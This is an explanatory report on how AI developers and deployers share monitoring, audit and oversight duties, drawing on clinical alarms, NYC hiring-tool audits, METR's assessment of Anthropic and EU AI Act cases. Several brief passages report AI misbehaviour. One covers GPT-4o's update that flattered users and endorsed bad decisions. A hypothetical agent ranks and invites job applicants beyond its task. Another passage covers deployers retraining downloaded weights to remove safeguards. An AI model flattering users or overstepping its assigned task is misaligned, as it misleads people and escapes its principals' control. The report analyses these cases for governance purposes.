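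According to *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, only 46.1 per cent of the same documents gave detailed performance results, and only 3.6 per cent reported patients' race or ethnicity. A hospital would often have been unable to tell from them whether a device suited its own patients.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival. The researchers found the registrations through links on FDA pages, so they would have missed trials that those pages didn't mention. They also point out that the FDA has monitoring information it doesn't publish, but hospitals can't use that information when choosing a device.

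Reports of harm don't make up for gaps in monitoring. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2 per cent of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, and recalls for 5.8 per cent. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. The lower rates could mean that AI devices are safer, or that staff are less likely to recognise their failures, especially when an alarm doesn't sound.

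The reports that do arrive are often poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports in the FDA's public database on AI devices authorised from 2010 through 2023, and found many entries missing, vague or misleading. The reports also contained nothing about the size or representativeness of a model's training data, which a developer would need to consider when looking for the cause of a failure.

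Researchers have published few studies of monitoring in daily practice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found that earlier reviews consistently recommended monitoring but agreed little on what to measure or when to act. For a second review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after development, only some of which monitored live systems. Most of the evidence from live systems came from wealthy countries, and much of it concerned radiology. The reviewers did not search vendors' documents or regulators' databases, so they may have missed monitoring that companies do privately.

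### Financial firms and their suppliers

British financial firms also depend heavily on systems they did not build. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed firms four times, most recently for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third parties supplied AI in 53 per cent of the systems that mattered most to the firms.

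Only 24 per cent of firms surveyed said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances about safety. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. About 100 firms completed the whole survey. If the same firms answered both questions, at least 5 per cent claimed a deep understanding but still relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

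The previous survey used different questions, so the two don't show a clear trend. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI in 2024 had only a "partial understanding" of it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that a third of all AI uses were third-party systems. That figure covers minor uses as well as important ones, so the rise from 33 to 53 per cent may be largely due to the change in what the surveys counted.

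A firm can monitor a model without understanding how it works. A bank can compare the credit scores it buys with its borrowers' repayments, as US supervisors advise, without knowing how the vendor calculated the scores. But a bank that relies mainly on the vendor's assurances may not learn of a fault until it loses money, and a default can take a year or more to appear. A vendor that serves many banks could notice a common fault much earlier if the banks shared their results with it.

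### How long one hospital needs to notice a decline

Even a hospital with good staff and complete records may see too few patients to detect a moderate decline in performance. Suppose the ward alarm's sensitivity, the share of deteriorations it catches, falls from 90 to 85 per cent. If the hospital treats 500 patients a month and 2 per cent of them deteriorate, it has ten real cases a month. On average, the alarm would have caught nine of them before the decline and would catch 8.5 now, a difference too small to detect from one month's results.

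To calculate how many cases it needs, the hospital must decide how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5 per cent chance of reporting a decline when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the decline if it is real. The number of cases is then approximately

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.85,

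n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 252.

If 2 per cent of patients deteriorate, the hospital must observe about 12,600 patients to see 252 cases, which takes just over two years. Twenty hospitals of the same size would together see 200 cases a month and could reach 252 in five to six weeks.

The wait depends heavily on what the hospital is trying to detect.

| Decline to detect | Real cases needed | One hospital | Twenty hospitals together |
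|---|---|---|---|
| From 90 to 60 per cent | 13 | 6 weeks | 2 days |
| From 90 to 85 per cent | 252 | 25 months | 5 to 6 weeks |
| From 90 to 85 per cent, in a group that makes up a fifth of patients | 252 in that group | 10.5 years | 6 months |
| From 90 to 85 per cent, when the old sensitivity is also an estimate from the hospitals' own records | 540 before the decline and 540 after | 4.5 years for each period | 12 weeks for each period |

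The first row shows that one hospital can detect a collapse quickly. It uses exact probabilities because the formula is unreliable for so few cases. The third row applies to checks for bias. A hospital that sincerely reports monitoring its alarm for bias could still have almost no chance of noticing, within the product's lifetime, a five-point decline for a minority of its patients.

The second row assumes that the hospital knows the old sensitivity was exactly 90 per cent. If the hospital took that figure from the vendor's tests, it might mistake a difference between its own patients and the vendor's for a decline. The last row avoids this problem by comparing the hospital's earlier results with its later ones, which takes far longer.

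A hospital could examine its data every month instead of waiting two years, but it would need a stricter test each time to avoid frequent false warnings. If it tested each month's cases separately and accepted a 5 per cent chance of a false warning in each test, it could have a nearly even chance of at least one a year. It can also measure false alerts sooner than missed cases, because false alerts are usually much more common and each one leaves a record.

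### Why the vendor has to monitor too

By the time one hospital has seen 252 cases at the lower sensitivity, the alarm will have missed about 13 more patients than it would have at its original sensitivity. Across twenty hospitals, there will be about 250 additional missed patients if each hospital waits for its own evidence, compared with about 13 if they combine their results from the start.

This is the strongest practical reason for requiring vendors to monitor their products after sale, as the EU AI Act will for high-risk systems. A vendor deals with every customer and knows which version each one runs. It can investigate the cause and send all of them a correction. Hospitals could pool their results without the vendor, for example through a professional body, but they would still need the vendor to repair the alarm.

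Combining results reveals only declines that the hospitals share. If the alarm gets worse at just one of the twenty, the combined sensitivity falls from 90 to 89.75 per cent, and the vendor probably won't notice. That hospital might have changed its laboratory equipment or be treating a different group of patients. The vendor can look at each hospital separately, but then it has no more cases to work with than the hospital does. Local staff may know about the new equipment long before the statistics show a problem, so the vendor's monitoring cannot replace theirs.

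### What interrupts the exchange of information

The calculation assumes that every case involves the same version of the alarm, which many hospitals couldn't confirm. Black Book found that 37 per cent of hospitals had incomplete records of data inputs and model versions, as reported by HIT Consultant (2025). Some hospitals may not know whom to ask. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 16.8 per cent in 2024. Such a large increase in one year may partly reflect differences in who filled in the survey.

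An unannounced update makes a decline in sensitivity harder to detect. Suppose sensitivity falls to 85 per cent only halfway through the hospital's 25 months, when the vendor changes the alarm. The hospital's average over the whole period would be 87.5 per cent, and its chance of detecting the decline would fall from 80 per cent to below 40. The hospital could analyse the two periods separately if it knew the date of the update. The vendor may not know the date either, if the company hosting the underlying model changed that model without notice.

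Privacy rules can also keep data from reaching the developer. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about a model that predicts postpartum depression. One developer said it was "really hard" to have data that could not identify patients but were still useful.

Privacy need not prevent the vendor from estimating sensitivity, which requires only two counts from each hospital for each version: the real cases and the cases the alarm caught. These counts reveal much less than patient records, although very small counts for a minority group might still identify someone. Privacy is harder to protect once the vendor detects a decline, because finding the cause usually requires detailed records.

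The hospital also has to establish which patients deteriorated. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Outcomes were usually available within hours or days in acute care, but took weeks for diagnosis and imaging.

Even when outcomes are known quickly, they can give a misleading measure of an alarm's accuracy, because a useful alarm changes what happens to patients. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without help, the alarm catches 90, and nurses respond in time to prevent 33 of those deteriorations. The records then show 67 deteriorations, of which the alarm caught 57. Its measured sensitivity is 85 per cent, although it caught 90 per cent of the patients who needed help. From these records alone, the hospital cannot tell the nurses' success from the decline in the alarm's performance that it was trying to detect. Reviewers could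 correct for this by reading the notes of patients who recovered after an alert, but that takes time and their judgments may differ.

When a warning sign appears, it may be unclear who should respond. Chang and colleagues found that 74 per cent of hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive AI. They could check each other's work, or each could leave the work to another. HIT Consultant reports that in a third of hospitals it was unclear whether IT, quality and safety, or compliance teams were responsible for AI governance. The people Benda and colleagues interviewed wanted accountability but disagreed about who should be accountable, and the developers stressed that accountability should be shared.

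El Arab and colleagues concluded in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* that monitoring was easier to act on when there was a way to correct problems and an organisation ready to use it. For the ward alarm, the hospital and the vendor could agree before installation how large a decline would trigger an investigation, who would investigate, and when the hospital would switch the alarm off. Otherwise, the hospital could spend two years gathering evidence of a decline and then have to start negotiating what to do.

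## How audits work across the two organisations

An audit has to combine evidence from different organisations, because each one's records can look sound by themselves. If the vendor's instructions for the ward alarm exclude children but the hospital's logs include eight-year-old patients, an auditor will notice the mismatch only by comparing the two.

### What the auditor asks each party for

The auditor would usually begin with the deployer, because its actual use of the system determines which versions, settings and tests matter.

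| Subject | From the developer | From the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Design records, intended uses, known limitations and instructions | What staff use the system for, and where they depart from the instructions |
| Performance | Test results, including poor ones, and a description of the test data | Error rates and outcomes for its own patients, borrowers or applicants |
| Versions | A dated list of versions and changes | The version, settings and thresholds in use on each date |
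| Human oversight | Evidence that people can catch errors with this interface | Who checked outputs, their training, and their overrides with reasons |
| Failures | Complaints from all customers, and the corrections it made | Incidents, reports to the developer, and corrective action |
| Access | The means to run the system and, for some questions, its weights | Logs, and staff to interview |

The auditor then checks a sample of these records. It might rerun some of the vendor's tests, follow ten alerts from the log to the patients' notes, and ask the nurses named there what they did.

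The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Confirming that a hospital kept its logs requires no access to the model. To confirm the alarm's accuracy, the auditor must run it on cases the vendor has not seen. To check a claim about the model's internal mechanism, the auditor needs the weights, or at least a developer willing to run experiments while the auditor watches.

Lan and colleagues list specific checks for that last kind of claim. If a developer says that an internal feature represents a concept, the auditor should ask how often the feature stays inactive when the concept is present. If the developer says that a small circuit produces a behaviour, the auditor should remove each part in turn, because a part whose removal makes no difference doesn't belong in the explanation.

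### Reconstructing one rejected application

Suppose a retailer rejects an applicant for a manager's job. A vendor's screening tool gave her 58 points out of 100, and the retailer's cut-off was 60. She suspects that the tool marked her down for a two-year career break. An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Get from the retailer the CV as the tool received it, the score, the cut-off in force that day, and the name of anyone who reviewed the rejection.
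2. Get from the vendor the version then running, its settings, and its instructions on choosing a cut-off.
3. Submit the same CV to the same version. A score of 58 suggests that the investigator has the right system.
4. Change only the dates, so that the break disappears, and submit the CV again. If the score rises to 66, the break cost her the interview.
5. Ask the vendor why breaks matter, and search its design records and test results for signs that it knew.
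6. Search the retailer's logs for other applicants with career breaks, and find out how often recruiters overrode the score and what the retailer did about earlier complaints.

The trail is most likely to break at the third step, because the vendor or the company hosting the underlying model may have since replaced the version. The retailer can't help if its version records are incomplete, as they were at many hospitals in the Black Book survey.

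A tool built on a language model may also give the same CV different scores on different runs. If the investigator submits the CV 20 times and it reaches the pass mark of 60 six times, the best estimate is that the applicant had roughly a 30 per cent chance of passing, which she might also reasonably object to.

The first step can also fail if the retailer changed the cut-off without recording it, or logged that a recruiter confirmed the rejection but not why. The investigator could then show how the tool treats career breaks, but not that it decided this case.

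### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City requires employers to obtain audits of hiring software that they usually did not build. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially help employers assess candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

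The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the enforcing agency, states in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the vendor is not responsible for the audit. A vendor may still commission one and coordinate data collection, but the employer must make sure a valid audit exists.

The data normally come from real use of the tool, and the auditor may pool records from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead. The city sets no requirements for test data. If applicants have not given their race or sex, the auditor may not infer it.

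The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of sex and race or ethnicity, and for combinations of them:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this is only a rule of thumb. The city sets no pass mark and requires no action after a bad result, but other discrimination laws still apply.

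For tools that score candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss the disparity that matters to applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

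An auditor can do all this with a table of scores and demographic categories, without seeing the model. The law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the scores predict good work, or to measure bias by age or disability. The rejected applicant with the career break would learn nothing about her own case from the audit.

### What the published audits contain

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a systematic search of employers' websites, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that this search found 13 different audit reports. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so when an audit is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

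Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of them use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

About 75 per cent of the reports used historical data and 16 per cent used test data. The rest didn't make clear which. In at least one case, the test data were applicant scores from a random-number generator, so the audit couldn't show anything about how the tool treats real people.

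Pooling data from several employers made it hard to tell whose applicants an audit described. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports that seemed to share results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. The law allows pooling, but employers can set different cut-offs, so one employer's practice could be discriminatory even if the pooled figures look fair.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Missing data made even the better results uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the tool had evaluated some applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have no recorded category, the group's true selection rate lies in the range

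s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x).

In the example above, suppose 50 more applicants did not state their sex and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40/150, or about 0.27, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 0.6, and the ratio would rise to 1.2, making men the disadvantaged group.

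By this method, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, because the method assigns every applicant of unknown background to a single group. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The audits would also do little to help reconstruct a decision. In 86 per cent of them, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. In 62 per cent, they could not identify the job. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

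### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's agency had found one.

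Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list other failings, including that the agency handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations unless it received a complaint. They write that the agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, carries out audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

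Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but each would still measure the same few things. The city would also have to change what auditors measure and publish, and require vendors to supply version histories. Currently, the employer is responsible for an audit that may depend on records only the vendor has.

### An assurance framework with questions for both sides

An outside reviewer can examine how people made decisions about a system as well as the system's results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) call this combined review "assurance" and present a procedure they designed for it.

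The assessor interviews people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. The questions cover the system from the original business case to monitoring. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, and rates each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", scoring the process and its outcome separately.

Under the framework, an assessor asks developers how they handled missing values, why they chose their performance measures, how the model performs for different groups, and why they did not use a more interpretable model. Deployers have to explain what convinced them the system was ready, how they monitor it, and how they know when to update it or return to an earlier version. The assessor also asks leaders what would cause them to shut the system down. The lowest overall grade is "inadequate access to perform the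 evaluation", so an organisation can't improve its result by withholding evidence.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One was a large company's tool for tagging business documents, for which they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people involved with it.

The interviews revealed problems that testing the models would have missed. The company had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI. It had not adequately consulted the intended users, who received the tool poorly. The company never deployed it. An end-user of the housing system wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Both projects had lost knowledge when staff left, and three successive teams had worked on the housing system.

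Six experts in auditing and governance generally found the framework clear and comprehensive. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such a review. Others thought the framework needed changes for companies that use another firm's model.

The trial is weak evidence about audits that cross company boundaries. The framework uses "deployers" to mean the people who pilot a system and fit it into existing work, and in both projects some of these people had also developed the system. An assessor of the ward alarm, by contrast, would have to get answers from separate companies with conflicting interests.

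Kim and colleagues also did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation. The framework's own scale might require an assessor with so little evidence to give the lowest grade. The consulting firm PwC helped fund the work, and firms like it could sell such reviews.

### Outside evaluation of frontier developers

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

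Evaluators must have adequate access for the evaluation. That access can include the model's activations but doesn't have to, so some evaluators may be able to verify only how the model behaves. The safety chapter, like California's SB 53, covers large-scale risks, so these evaluators would not test the ward alarm.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. No audit has taken place under the law yet. The audits' value will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and the standards they use to assess developers.

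Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's reported cash against its bank statements, but an auditor of an AI company has no comparable record for checking a claim that a model is safe. The auditor could still check narrower claims, for example that the company ran the tests it described.

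### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of outside access comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes access earlier in the year to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to information about how the companies used them. METR then spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

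Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, about half a year of work for one person. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but METR got 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. The difference may be because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks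 than others.

Internal data allowed METR to test explanations that outsiders could not. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development. METR's best guess was that AI caused most of the acceleration, but it did not measure AI's contribution. METR also relied on data that Anthropic supplied.

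Readers can check much less than the evaluators can. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether important findings depended on it. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

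METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions matter more, because other researchers who might interpret the evidence differently cannot examine it.

METR's access was still useful to the public because it allowed a comparison between what Anthropic had published and what the company knew. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had "not yet" sped up research by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

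The public wording was defensible but gave readers a misleading impression, a criticism that only someone with both the public and non-public versions could have made. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

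The assessment covered the pace of research inside one company. It did not cover how a model produces its answers or how customers use the model, so a hospital cannot rely on it for assurance about an alarm built on Claude.

### Secrecy, security and independence

Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It would rather give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. It said the redactions in METR's assessment removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. Withholding this information may be good for safety, but it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the public can't tell how much each reason accounts for the redactions.

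Cotra objects to relying on private judgement because researchers need to see evidence to develop safety standards. Her argument is strongest for frontier models, where the methods are least settled. Full publication could do harm, so a reasonable minimum is METR's practice of describing what is missing and how far the conclusions depend on it. A second evaluator with the same access could also check the first one's interpretation.

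Trade secrets are a much weaker reason for withholding evidence about ordinary products. An auditor of a hiring tool needs version dates, cut-offs, and counts of applicants by group. Publishing most of these would reveal little of use to competitors, and the auditor could examine anything more sensitive in confidence.

Security is a better reason to limit access, since every outside copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but regarded both incidents as near misses.

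Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's computers, but the developer might then be able to watch what they look for. This is presumably why the European Commission can order a company to switch off logging during an evaluation.

Independence is harder to secure. New York City bars auditors who work for the employer or vendor, helped develop or distribute the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. But the city doesn't approve or choose auditors, so an employer or vendor can look for a lenient one. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that graded tools on whether they "passed", even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. None of its published audits contained a fail. Employers may have left worse results unpublished, but that would also make the public record misleading.

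METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it received free use of the company's models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. As evidence of closeness, he cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He argues that accountants' independence rules might disqualify some METR staff.

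METR publicly criticised the August report, which is evidence against the idea that METR simply protects Anthropic. The objection that embedded evaluators lack authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't send them away. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid conflict with that company, even if it never acts on that reason.

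A legal right of access would remove that dependence, but regulators would still need people with the skills to use it. Few people seem to have those skills, so the same organisations may advise both developers and regulators. METR, for example, has worked with five large AI developers and also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

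## Cases in which the roles merge or shift

The division between developer and deployer is clearest when one company sells a finished system and another uses it unchanged. It is less clear in four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access to the internals | Information about use | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Developer | Developer sees requests, unless it has agreed not to keep them; deployer sees outcomes | Developer, for every customer; deployer, for itself |
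| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy | Deployer | Each deployer, for its own copy |
| Agent that chooses its own tools and tasks | Usually the developer | Developer sees the requests to a hosted model; deployer sees what the agent did in its systems | Deployer, by withdrawing permissions; developer, by cutting off a hosted model |
| Developer's internal use | Developer | Developer; outsiders see only what happens to them | Developer |

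### Hosted models that change during use

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and endorsed bad decisions, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update.

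OpenAI fixed the fault for everyone within days, which no deployer could have done, but its control over the model had also let it introduce the fault everywhere at once. It saw so many conversations and still made the mistake because the ratings measured whether people liked an answer rather than whether it was good for them.

A business that builds on a hosted model can often choose a dated version, which stays the same until the developer withdraws it. The ward alarm's vendor could use one and repeat its tests before moving to a newer version. The hospital would have to ask whether the vendor had done both.

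Developers also try out new versions on live users. CERRE describes A/B tests, in which a provider randomly sends some users to an updated model and compares the results with the current one. Such trials can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but they can also hide a fault from the deployer. Suppose the company hosting the alarm's model sends a tenth of requests to a new version that catches 70 per cent of deteriorations instead of 90. The hospital's overall figure becomes

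0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 88 per cent.

With ten real cases a month and the same tolerance for error as in the earlier calculation, the hospital would need about 1,470 cases to detect this decline, which would take 12 years. If its records showed which version had handled each patient, it would need only about 25 cases handled by the new version, which would take two years. The host could find the fault much sooner by comparing the versions across all its customers, but only if the customers sent it their patients' outcomes.

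The legal status of these trials is unclear. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act has a procedure for testing in real-world conditions, which includes a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. An A/B test inside a high-risk system could count either as research on a new version or as deployment of a modified system, and deployment might require a new conformity assessment.

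How much the host can see of its customers' use depends partly on its contracts. Under its standard terms in 2025, OpenAI could keep business customers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and approved customers could arrange to have none stored. A hospital has good reason to want that arrangement for patients' data. But the host then can't look up the request behind a missed alert, so the vendor or the hospital has to keep the record.

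A host that keeps full records of how a model is used may still understand little of that use. According to CERRE, a provider with many customers may find it impossible to monitor all their uses, and one with few customers may still not know how they have built the model into their work. For example, the host might see a patient's vital signs and the resulting alert, but not whether a nurse came.

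Under Article 89 of the Act, a vendor that builds on another company's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if it suspects that company of breaking the rules. This could help a vendor that has asked for documentation and not received it, but not one whose only complaint is that its supplier released a worse model.

### Weights that the developer cannot recall

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1. The next month the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, which the original tended to avoid. Perplexity reported using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics. It didn't need DeepSeek's help for this training, or for its later check that the model had kept its ability in mathematics and reasoning.

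A hospital with the right staff could likewise look for the blood-test shortcut in its own copy of a model, retrain it and test the result. It could also keep a copy of every version it had used, so an auditor could reproduce an old alert long after the developer had switched to newer versions.

But a deployer can remove a safeguard just as Perplexity removed a restriction. The developer's licence may forbid this, but the developer cannot see what people do with their copies, so it would have to find out about the removal before it could enforce the licence.

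The developer also cannot take back a model once people have downloaded its weights. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, but people had already copied it and versions remained available elsewhere. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone in days, but a developer that finds a fault in downloadable weights can only publish a warning and a corrected version. Each deployer then has to notice the warning and act on it.

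The law does little to keep the two parties in contact. CERRE points out that the AI Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies someone else's system to tell the original provider. Providers must register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but a developer would have to search the database to find products built on its model, and the entries might not name the model.

A hospital that turned downloaded weights into a ward alarm would normally have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. If it modified the model heavily enough, it could also take on the duties of a general-purpose model's provider. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, exempt a company's own model from those further duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The exemption doesn't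 cover models with systemic risk.

The hospital would probably fail the first condition because the alarm would be part of the care it provides. CERRE warns that other organisations could lose the exemption without noticing, for instance when a back-office model gradually becomes necessary to a customer-facing service.

### Agents and the idea of an intended purpose

The EU's high-risk duties depend heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The ward alarm's vendor uses this purpose to decide which patients to include in its tests, and the hospital uses it to decide what to monitor. The provider of a general-purpose agent can't be as specific, because customers give the agent many kinds of task and it chooses many of the steps.

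Schnurr's paper for CERRE examines the problem through progressively harder cases. In one, university teachers use a general-purpose assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions. Assessing students is a high-risk use, but it is unclear whether the assistant's part in it is large enough for this case to count as one.

In a harder case, the provider gives its assistant the ability to plan and use outside tools, and a customer connects it to systems throughout the organisation. The assistant may then contribute to a high-risk purpose that nobody deployed it for.

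A retailer might tell such an agent to make sure its shops have enough staff for Christmas. The agent then finds last year's job applications, ranks the applicants and invites the highest-ranked to interviews. A tool sold for ranking applicants would be high-risk, but the provider sold this one as an office assistant, and the retailer asked only for enough staff. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system when it changes a system's purpose, and neither company decided to do that.

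One solution is to hold the retailer responsible because it gave the agent access to the applications. That would encourage companies to limit what their agents can access. But it could also turn any business with an assistant that can access many applications into a provider, which would have to write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment.

The law could instead hold the assistant's provider responsible, since the provider may be able to train the agent not to rank applicants. But the provider doesn't know what is in the retailer's files, and its terms may prohibit high-risk use. CERRE asks whether such a prohibition should have to be backed by technical safeguards.

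The test for a substantial modification doesn't help either, because a general-purpose assistant usually has no original assessment to compare it with. CERRE wants the Commission's guidance to explain how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation whose systems it acts in.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, sees no need to change the law. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reports her view that the Act's technology-neutral rules on generative AI and risk mitigation already cover agents. In October she called the rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Yet an official European Commission help page describes the Commission's regulatory thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

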